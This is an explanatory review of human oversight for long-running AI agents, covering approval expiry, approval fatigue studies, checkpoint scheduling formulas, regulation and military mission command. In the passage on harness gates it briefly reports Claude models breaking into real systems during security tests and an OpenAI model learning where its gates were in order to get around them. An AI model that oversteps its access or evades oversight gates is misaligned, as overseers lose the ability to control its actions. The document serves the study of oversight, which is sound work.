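The fixed program gave the original approvals in both columns, so they were correct by definition, whereas real guardrails make mistakes. In a third measurement, four small or older language models judged actions on DeltaIoT, and 11.5% to 36.8% of the actions they approved were unacceptable eight steps later. Some of those actions may have been unacceptable from the start, so the percentages may include mistaken approvals as well as expired ones. Nobody has yet tested the lifetime rule on approvals from a language model.

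The rule divides the distance to the limit by the recent change per step:

lifetime in steps = (limit − current reading) ÷ average recent change per step

In DeltaIoT the limit is a packet loss of 0.10, so the network may lose up to a tenth of its data packets. If the current reading is 0.06 and has been changing by 0.005 per step, the distance to the limit is 0.04 and the approval lasts eight steps. If the reading has been changing by 0.01 per step, the approval lasts four. The system would go ahead with an action due to take effect after eight steps in the first case, but would use a fallback action in the second. The average change ignores direction, so a quickly improving reading also shortens the approval's lifetime.

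The rule fails when there is a sudden jump, because the average includes only past changes. Suppose interference raises the packet loss from 0.06 to 0.11 in a single step. The network is now over the limit, but the approval still has seven steps left. To prevent this, the operator would have to divide by the largest possible change in one step. If that is 0.05, the approval lasts less than one step, so no action could wait after being approved.

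A rule can also have a low expiry rate because it blocks too much. A simpler rule that used only the distance to the limit had no expired approvals in any of the five systems, perhaps because it let little through. Shraga and colleagues checked the effect on performance only in DeltaIoT. The system's average score there was −960 both with no rule and with the full rule, but it fell to −1050 with the distance-only rule and −1200 with a fixed deadline for every approval. This is evidence against the obvious policy of letting all approvals lapse after a set time, such as an hour, though results from one simulator aren't conclusive.

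These results may not carry over to tasks lasting days. In the paper's example, eight steps correspond to a two-second delay in a system that makes a decision every quarter of a second. Such a control loop produces a steady stream of readings, and the rule needs a single number with a known limit. The migration had no such number. A working export tool gives no gradual warning that it will fail in an hour, and when a sales team decides to log in, the number of users jumps from zero to several. Over days, most of the changes that matter are probably sudden like these. A long-running agent also changes its own surroundings, for example by filling the disk it is working on.

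The more general proposal in *Approved Too Late* is easier to apply elsewhere. Each approval would record what the reviewer checked and when, what makes the approval expire or require a new check, and what the agent should do if it expires. For a long task, the expiry condition could be an event, such as a change of data source. The fallback needs as much thought as the condition, because stopping can be unsafe. An agent that stops midway through the migration could leave some new orders in one database and some in the other.

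### Approving exploration first

Some approvals are too broad because the reviewer gives them before anyone knows what the task requires. Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorization, in which the user first approves limited exploration. The agent then uses what it learns to look for an adequate plan within the access it already has. If it finds none, it asks separately for the specific extra access it needs.

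On Friday, the data manager might let the agent read the old database, measure the free disk space and export a few hundred records as a trial. The agent discovers that the disk is too full for the whole job. It first looks for a solution within its limits, such as copying in smaller batches. If that won't work, it asks for permission to clear the shared backup folder. Because the request names the folder, the manager can find out whose files are in it before answering.

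The order matters because a plan can make broad access look necessary. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways for an assistant to write a report. One processes approved records on the user's machine, and the other retrieves a larger set of data and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, so a reviewer who sees only that plan can't tell that the task could be done with less access. They recommend that a request for wider access include an explanation of what the access would allow and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

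Staging also helps keep an approval current, since the reviewer decides on the wider access closer to the time the agent uses it. But a successful trial export on Friday doesn't guarantee that the tool will work on Saturday. Exploration also carries risks, because withdrawing access later can't recall information the agent has already sent elsewhere. Zhou and Zhang offer staging as a direction for research and report no experiment on it.

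Asking in stages also means asking more often, so they suggest letting one approval cover several related operations for as long as its conditions hold. The manager's approval on Saturday could then cover forty batches of records, provided each came from the live database. Switching to Thursday's backup would have required a new request.

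## Do people still judge carefully at each checkpoint?

A reviewer may approve without thinking even when the checkpoint comes at the right moment and the question is the right one. The data manager in the weekend migration faced only three checkpoints in three days, but a developer supervising a coding agent may face dozens in an afternoon. Each may show a command with little explanation of its effects, and the developer may have been doing something else while the agent worked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls the usual result approval fatigue: people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

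### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

The most direct test of whether people still judge carefully is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

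The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews each action in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had blocked. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers' performance early in a session is more worrying. They already let through about five in six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions alone wouldn't fix much. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work. The decline may overstate the effect of fatigue, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been less careful from the start.

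The testers had no projects of their own at stake. People guarding their own files would probably take more care, though a real deadline might offset some of that. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it published the results while announcing that the automated check would become the default. The 89% covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, so a fair comparison also needs the number of safe commands that the people and the automated check would each stop. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers protect their own machines.

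### Results from outside the company

Independent tests have produced much higher figures. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people with no professional software background as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action.

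| Test | How common the bad requests were | Share that people blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Wauters | About 34% of commands | About 66% |
| Yan, group that decided every action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

People did far better when bad requests were common. It also helped that the players knew they were looking for threats and that Yan described every action in plain language. But dangerous requests are rare in real work, and in that respect Anthropic's experiment is the most realistic of the three. The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands, including a routine one for clearing out old build files, which they blocked 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of the players caught every threat while blocking no more than one safe command in five.

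Players of the game also did worse when they needed context to see that a command was dangerous. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, but they approved "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time. That command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and in the game the script sent data to an outside server. Players could have read the script in the history log just above the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found 31 in which approval prompts showed users a command but not what it would do to their files.

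In 80 of those reports, the user had let the agent run without asking permission, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session, so fatigue can remove a checkpoint entirely. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They recommend that tools stop treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired.

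*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore argues, from a model of reviewers who tire, that adding gates can make an agent less safe. As an invented example, suppose an agent issues 100 commands, four of them dangerous. If a gate sends ten commands to a reviewer, including three of the dangerous ones, a fresh reviewer might catch 80% of those three, or 2.4 on average. If it sends all 100, a tired reviewer might catch only 40% of the four, or 1.6 on average. The result depends on how quickly reviewers tire, which the model has to assume.

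### Do reviewers relax with experience?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents in public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in their first tenth of reviews and 42.4% in their last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

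Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents should have kept inspecting the code as closely. The number of comments can't show whether they are right, because better code also attracts fewer comments. All four main agents were updated during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. The study shows that reviewers' behaviour changed, but it is unknown whether they made more mistakes.

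Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Many actions, such as reading a password file, leave no trace in the code, so a careful code review won't reveal them later.

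Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after adjusting for how much and how long they had used agents. The respondents were volunteers, and the survey can't show cause and effect, but it gives little support to the idea that warnings alone will make people careful.

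### Why do people reject plans but not commands?

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. This difference is not enough to conclude that people judge plans well and commands badly.

Neither figure measures how well people judge. If only one command in a hundred deserved rejection, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands, and a reviewer who approved 97% might be rejecting the wrong ones. The high approval rate is suspicious mainly because people in the experiment approved plainly dangerous commands.

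Users may reject a good plan because they left something out of the request, prefer another approach, or changed their minds on reading it. Rejecting a plan also discards little work, and the user still has the task in mind. A permission prompt interrupts work already under way, and the user may have to reconstruct why the agent wants to run the command. The contrast suggests that people engage more with plans. To find out whether they also judge plans better, someone would have to plant errors in plans and count how many of them users catch.

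Related studies give reason to doubt that people judge carefully at each checkpoint. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied 248 people using agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights, and found that plans that merely seemed plausible easily misled users about how far to trust the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked through a realistic statistical problem with Claude Code. Each decision had two defensible answers, such as measuring a farm's yield per hectare or per dollar spent, and the one the agent favoured was picked at random. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time. If they had ignored it, they would have matched it about half the time.

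Both answers in that trial were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. But a random draw largely settled decisions that experts supposedly keep for themselves. The analysts did not know about the draw, and about half of those surveyed later rated the final recommendation as more their own idea than the AI's (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

Even if people judge plans well, this helps less on long tasks. A user reviews the plan before anything has gone wrong, and when the agent later departs from it, the user usually sees the departure as a command to approve. If the migration had required approval for file operations, the manager would have seen the overwriting of the shared folder as one more prompt, perhaps after forty harmless ones.

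### Returning to work that nobody watched

People hand over long tasks so they can do something else in the meantime. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology firm a web-browsing agent and had them run three tasks at once. Participants wanted to leave the agent alone and check its work later, but they found the record of its steps long and repetitive. Ten of 12 attempts to compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family ended in a wrong answer. In one attempt to order pizza, the log listed three items in the shopping cart and the participant believed it, though the browser showed two.

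The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The groups were small, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected, but the extra confidence suggests that a clearer summary may not solve the problem.

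*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of the same kind of misplaced confidence in 36 people with at least basic programming skills. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not catch, and participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They missed or failed to fix the fault in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The manager who saw matching row counts on Sunday also had a passed check that could not reveal the fault.

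Time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether participants had resolved a hidden fault. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved one and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Better programmers also resolved more hidden faults, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Seeing a fault that the checks had exposed seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an exposed one, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between.

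Reviewers can't easily spend more time on each review when agents produce so much. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Reviewers with this much material must choose what to read, so they need some idea of where the agent is likely to have gone wrong.

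### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

The worry that automation makes its supervisors worse at supervising long predates AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft in which machines handled routine operation and people stepped in when something went wrong. These operators practise less, so their skills fade, yet they take over in unusual conditions that demand more skill than normal. They also lack a current picture of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, whereas someone responding to an alarm may have to act at once.

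Bainbridge added that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. This favours checkpoints over watching an agent's log all day. But her point about operators needing a current picture of the system counts against checkpoints that expect an instant answer. She also noted that requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Strauch, in a later review also titled *Ironies of Automation*, considers these issues still unresolved and credits Bainbridge with predicting problems that later caused accidents.

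Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to AI agents. They argue that overseeing an agent takes expertise, attention and an understanding of what it is doing, and that using agents erodes all three because people practice the work less and have to approve a stream of requests. They blame the design of current agents, which are built for speed and task completion and leave users to work out how to supervise them.

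They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train the agent on it. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training would favour such summaries even if nobody intended it, making it easier for users to approve without thinking.

The paper is a position paper, and some of its claims have more evidence than others. The experiments above support the claim that reviewers miss things, and Anthropic's experiment is evidence that review declines within a session. There is much less evidence that months of supervising agents damage a person's skills. Mitchell and colleagues base that claim partly on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and on developers' own accounts. The feedback loop is plausible, but no one has yet demonstrated it in a deployed agent.

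One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a plan. They accept that better tools would help but doubt that tools are enough, and so far the browser study supports that doubt.

### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups. Some add deliberate friction, for example by having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. Others reduce the number of decisions by presenting related actions together, or monitor the quality of review by tracking how long people take. Organisations can also have staff regularly do the work without AI, schedule breaks and rotate reviewers, and assign reviews to someone who has the expertise and gains nothing from approving. The researchers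 do not test these measures on agents, and they warn that people may dislike the friction and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

One suggestion is to slow approvers down at important moments by asking, "What assumption does this approval rest on?" On Sunday evening, the data manager might have answered that the two row counts came from different databases, and then checked. If the question appeared at all forty prompts, people would soon click through it too.

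Letting users set boundaries in advance to save their attention worked badly in Yan's study. A second group of 35 people wrote standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything case by case. Their overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

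Feedback looks more promising. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28% of hidden faults in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they resolved 51% in the next three, though practice may explain some of the improvement. Most reviewers of real agents never get such feedback, because a bad approval may cause no visible problems for weeks.

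Organisations could create that feedback by planting known errors in an agent's output, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, and sending reviewers who miss them for a break or retraining. Bainbridge considered a similar idea but rejected it because she thought operators would stop trusting a system that failed on purpose. Her objection is weaker if the harness reveals each planted error immediately and never carries it out. A few planted errors would be enough to measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Keeping reviewers alert would probably take many more, because the effect of a visible fault wore off quickly, and each one would add another prompt for them to review.

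## When do checkpoints fixed in advance work well?

Fixed checkpoints work best when the reason for stopping doesn't depend on how the task goes. For example, a firm may want a person to approve every large payment, whether the agent is following its plan or abandoned it hours ago. This kind of checkpoint doesn't depend on a plan, unlike most of the misplaced checkpoints described so far, which someone chose by reading a plan and marking its risky steps.

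Fixed checkpoints are also predictable. The data manager in the weekend migration knew on Friday which three decisions to expect, and could have arranged for a colleague who knew the old database to be reachable on Sunday evening. An agent that decides for itself when to ask may ask at three in the morning, or ask someone who can't answer.

An auditor can check fixed gates before and after the task. Beforehand, the auditor can read the list of gates and test each one with a harmless request, such as deleting an empty file. Afterwards, the auditor can compare the database's log with the harness's log, and any deletion without an earlier approval is a breach. If the agent only has to ask when it judges a deletion risky, the auditor can conclude much less from an unapproved deletion, because the agent may have correctly judged the deletion safe or may not have considered the risk at all.

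Passing such an audit is still weak evidence of good oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. Fixed checkpoints do well on a checklist, and even the firm in the migration would have passed one.

A gate in the harness also works when the agent's judgement is wrong. When Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, a harness that held every connection to an address outside the test network would have stopped them. But planners who believed there was no internet connection might not have thought to add such a gate. Predictability has a drawback here too, because a persistent agent can learn where the gates are and look for a way around them, as OpenAI found with its long-running model.

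### Gates on steps and gates on effects

A checkpoint can apply to a step in a plan, such as copying the records, or to a type of effect, such as deletion. In the migration, a checkpoint on effects could have paused any command that deletes or overwrites files outside the new database and the agent's own working folder. The agent would then have had to stop at the shared folder, which no step in the plan mentioned.

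The effect of a command can be hard to recognise. A harness can easily pause a command called "delete", but an agent can also destroy data by saving over a file, running a script with a harmless name, or shortening the time that a server keeps its backups. A checkpoint is more reliable when it is placed where the effect happens. If the file server refuses every change to the shared folder until the manager issues a one-time permission, it doesn't matter which command the agent uses.

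A checkpoint triggered by an effect, such as deleting a file, can also be too broad. An agent may delete hundreds of temporary files in an hour, and asking a person to approve each deletion would soon cause approval fatigue. The checkpoint therefore needs exceptions, and each exception relies on a prediction. For example, exempting the agent's working folder is safe only as long as nobody else keeps anything there.

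The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends requiring approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also suggests requiring approval for atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. A check for atypical behaviour might have caught the shared folder. But someone has to define "typical" in advance, and once a tool has failed, many of an agent's sensible actions will be atypical.

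A well-placed checkpoint can still have the wrong question. The manager's last checkpoint stopped the agent at the right moment, before it shut down the old database, but the checkpoint's question, about row counts, came from the plan. "What will exist nowhere else once the old database is off?" would have been a good question under any plan. The agent might have answered it wrongly, but the manager would at least have been thinking about Friday's customers.

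### When should users check a long series of steps?

Some tasks consist of many ordinary steps that may go wrong, with no single dangerous action. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the checkpoints that would take the least of the user's time. They began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including planning a trip and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning and read forward to the first wrong step. They told the agent how to fix it, then waited while the agent redid everything from there.

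The researchers built a model of this pattern. It gives each step a probability that the agent gets it right, and assumes that one mistake makes every later step wrong as well. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and the next check comes at step *j*. The expected time to finish is the sum of three parts:

- the time to confirm step *j*;
- the chance that every step from *i* + 1 to *j* is right, multiplied by the expected time to finish from *j*;
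- for each step *m* that could be the first wrong one, the chance of that error multiplied by the time it would cost. That time covers inspecting steps *i* + 1 to *m*, correcting *m*, redoing *m* to *j*, and finishing from *m* − 1, the last step known to be right.

A program starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from every earlier position.

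For the experiment, the researchers assumed that an agent filling an online shopping cart in eight steps gets each step right 87.5% of the time and takes 20 seconds to redo one. It would get all eight right only about 34% of the time. If step 1 is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. With a check after step 4, it would redo only four steps, which takes 80 seconds. But if the first error is at step 8, the earlier check takes up the user's time without reducing the rework.

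The main experiment had 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking video game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut average completion time from 264.7 seconds to 228.9 (13.54%). The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for the game and 7.5% for image editing. Participants confirmed more often with the checkpoints, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

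The checkpoints reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Every pair of runs in the comparison contained an error, but the assumed accuracy rates imply that about a third of runs would contain none. Extra checks only add time to an error-free run, so the average time saved in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

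The experiment is good evidence that fixed checkpoints can save time when the steps are known and resemble one another. The simulated agents made mistakes but never had to find a new route to the goal. In the user study, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with only one alternative, so the results don't show whether it beats a simple rule such as checking every four steps. People's own sense of when to check may be a poor substitute for a schedule. Many participants thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, but agents often failed at it.

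### How much does bad timing cost?

The model needs an estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes, and that estimate may be badly wrong once the task leaves its expected path. An older result suggests that this matters less than one might expect. Young worked out in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) how often a long computation should save its state so that a failure doesn't force it to start again. The best interval balances the time spent saving against the time spent repeating lost work. His formula sets it at the square root of (2 × the time one save takes × the average time between failures). At a computer installation he knew, a save took 15 seconds and failures came 14.72 hours apart on average, so the best interval was about 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers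 and practitioners have used his interval for fifty years.

The same reasoning applies to reviewing an agent, if a review takes the place of a save. Let C be the length of a review in minutes, r the number of errors per minute of work, and T the minutes of work between reviews. Reviewing costs C/T per minute worked. An error comes on average halfway through an interval, so it wastes T/2 minutes of work:

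time lost per minute worked = C/T + rT/2

The sum is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives T = √(2C/r), where T is the time between reviews, C is the length of a review and r is the error rate. With a one-minute review and one error per 800 minutes, the best interval is √1600, or 40 minutes.

Now suppose the export tool fails and the agent improvises, making errors four times as often. The best interval falls to 20 minutes, but nobody changes the schedule. The table shows the minutes lost per minute worked at different intervals.

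| Time between reviews | One error per 800 minutes | One error per 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.106 | 0.125 |
| 20 minutes | 0.063 | 0.100 |
| 40 minutes | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| 80 minutes | 0.063 | 0.213 |

Keeping the 40-minute schedule loses 0.125 minutes per minute worked, compared with the 0.10 that the best interval would lose. That is 25% more than necessary, but only a minute and a half per hour of work. Most of the increase comes from the extra errors, which would have doubled the loss from 0.05 to 0.10 even with perfect timing. A longer interval means more repeated work, but the time saved on reviews partly offsets it. Bad timing can therefore do little harm when the agent can redo the work.

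Young assumed that someone notices a failure when it happens, as when a machine crashes. An agent's mistakes usually stay hidden until the next review, so the work it does after a mistake is wasted too. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. The agent has to redo the whole segment, which removes the factor of 2 from Young's formula. The best interval in the example becomes √800, or about 28 minutes. If errors become four times as frequent, it falls to 14 minutes, and keeping the old interval again loses 25% more time than necessary.

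The researchers tested their version on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with chains of 16 arithmetic steps in which each answer fed into the next. The model got about 5% of the steps wrong. A program checked the work at set intervals and, if it found an error, sent the model back to the last correct result. The researchers set the cost of a check at 1, 4 or 16 times that of a model call. They correctly predicted that the cheapest of the intervals they compared would be 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively. The best interval doubled each time the cost of a check quadrupled, as expected if the interval grows with the square root of that cost.

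The checking program never missed an error, but any human reviewer will miss some. The agent then builds on the missed error until at least the next review and has more to redo. When errors are missed, the formulas give shorter intervals between reviews, but reviewing more often may tire the reviewer and lead to more missed errors. Young also assumed that failures are independent, though he noted that in practice they cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. An agent that has misunderstood its task may likewise repeat the same mistake soon after each correction.

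### Actions that nobody can redo

The calculation changes if an error destroys something. Let s be the number of irreversible errors per minute of work and H the loss from each, measured in minutes:

time lost per minute worked = C/T + rT/2 + sH

The last term does not depend on the interval T, so reviewing more often does not reduce it. Suppose one error in ten destroys data that takes 4,000 minutes to replace. With one error per 800 minutes, this happens once every 8,000 minutes, so sH is 4,000/8,000, or 0.5 minutes per minute worked. That is ten times the 0.05 minutes lost to reviews and repeated work when reviews happen every 40 minutes. Reviewing every 20 minutes instead would raise the total slightly, from 0.55 to 0.563, because the extra reviews take more time than they save in repeated work, and the agent has already destroyed the data by the time anyone looks.

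A gate before the action reduces the loss. Suppose the agent tries to delete or overwrite something important once every 100 minutes, and each request takes a minute to review. Review then takes 0.01 minutes per minute worked. If the reviewer catches half of the destructive errors, the expected loss from them falls from 0.5 to 0.25 minutes per minute worked. Even a reviewer who caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked in Anthropic's experiment, would save 0.068 minutes for every 0.01 spent on review. The times and losses here are invented, but they show why a gate can be worthwhile even when reviewers are poor. If nobody can replace what is lost, as with a leaked medical record, H can't sensibly be measured in minutes.

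More frequent reviews help when harm builds up gradually. If an agent is sending a wrong invoice to one customer after another, a review after 20 minutes can't undo the invoices already sent, but it leaves fewer customers affected than a review after 40 minutes.

A firm can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible by delaying its final effect. Deleted files can go to a holding area for a day, and outgoing messages can wait an hour before they leave. A review every 40 minutes would then catch mistakes while they can still be undone, and an imperfect schedule would do little harm. The delay has to be longer than the longest gap between reviews, including nights and weekends.

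The confirmation study's model counts only time, so it leaves out such losses. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions include mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

### Do official rules require fixed checkpoints?

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. It does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An agent that moves customer records between databases would probably not count as high-risk.

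*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires that people can monitor a system, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider has to identify the oversight measures before putting the system on the market, but one measure could be a procedure for adding or moving checkpoints during a task, so the provider would not have to fix every checkpoint in advance.

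The article contains one fixed checkpoint. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This checkpoint applies to what people do with the match, however the system reached it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

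Principle 10 of the 2026 Singapore Consensus is more relevant to long-running agents. The document, which has no legal force, followed an international meeting on AI safety in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The principle calls for human decisions at "defined intervention points", chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It doesn't require fixed checkpoints, since it also accepts live monitoring, review in batches and oversight assisted by AI. It advises developers to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, rather than set its autonomy permanently.

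IMDA's framework, which is also guidance, is more favourable to fixed gates. Under the framework, organisations should define in advance which checkpoints or actions need approval, and audit whether the oversight stays effective. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added case studies and new best practices, including some on people's tendency to rely too much on automation.

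Relaxing approvals for reliable agents makes sense for work that can be redone, where a lower error rate justifies a longer interval between approvals. It is riskier for irreversible actions, because a good record is weak evidence that rare disasters won't happen. An agent that has made 300 deletions without a mistake could still have an error rate of nearly 1%, since at that rate it would have about a one in twenty chance of making 300 deletions without a mistake. If a single wrong deletion could destroy the firm's customer records, 300 correct ones are not enough to justify removing the approval requirement.

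## What does mission command use instead of step-by-step approval?

Approval gates can keep an agent from destroying records, but they give it no guidance when the plan fails and the manager is asleep. Armies have long had the same problem, because a general can't approve every move of a unit that is miles away and under fire. Most Western armies have adopted mission command, in which the commander states what the operation is for and what it must achieve, sets some limits, and lets subordinates choose the method and change it when the situation changes. Subordinates need fewer approvals, but commanders still keep certain decisions for themselves.

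### From Prussia to NATO

In the U.S. Army's *Military Review* (2002), the German general Werner Widder traces mission command back to Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. New infantry regulations in 1812 gave senior commanders room to act independently, while the lower ranks still fought in massed columns. Faster-firing rifles later made troops spread out, which weakened central control. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian General Staff from 1857 to 1888, wanted officers to act on their own view of the situation when no orders could reach them, as long as they served the senior commander's intent. Opponents, who wanted to specify every action in battle, coined the German name *Auftragstaktik* in the early 1890s to show their disdain.

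The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) quotes American regulations from 1905 that warn against detailed instructions when the situation may change before an order arrives. Approvals can go stale for the same reason. NATO's top-level doctrine, *AJP-01*, also includes mission command among the tenets of joint operations. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes NATO's definition, which combines clear, centralised intent with decentralised execution. The paper contrasts this with Russia's rigid command from above.

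### The working parts

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. According to the U.S. Army manual, a statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. For the weekend migration, the data manager might have written: "On Monday morning, staff can find every current customer in the new database, and no department has lost any files. If we can't manage both, keep the old database running." This is easy to write knowing what went wrong, but it covers Friday's new customers and the shared folder without mentioning the export tool, the backup or the disk.

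A mission order gives subordinates a result to achieve and leaves the method to them. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, General Grant ordered General Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Johnston and damage the enemy's resources. Grant did not give him a plan of campaign, but asked Sherman to send one as early as possible. Sherman replied with how he would proceed and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general.

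Sherman's reply served as a backbrief, in which a subordinate explains the plan back to the commander before starting. This resembles the plan approval that coding agents already offer, but the commander is checking whether the subordinate understands the purpose of the operation. Sherman's remark about keeping Johnston busy showed that he did, which a list of marches would not have shown.

Control measures are limits and reference points that keep units from getting in each other's way. They include boundaries between units and phase lines, which commanders draw on the map to coordinate movement. The manual advises planners to draw control measures loosely, so that they don't tie units down and can still serve as common reference points when a unit has to leave the plan. The agent's equivalent might be a list of the folders it may write to.

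Commanders also list their critical information requirements, the facts they must learn at once because a decision depends on them. They may plan decision points, which are times or places at which they expect to choose between options, such as holding the reserve or sending it in once the enemy crosses a river. When the situation changes, they can issue a fragmentary order, a short order that amends only the parts of the original that no longer fit.

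| Part | Set before the operation | Renewed during the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's intent | Purpose and desired end state | Rarely, unless the purpose itself changes |
| Mission orders | Tasks and resources | By fragmentary orders |
| Control measures | Boundaries and reference points | When units need more room or closer coordination |
| Backbrief | The subordinate's first plan | When a new order changes the task |
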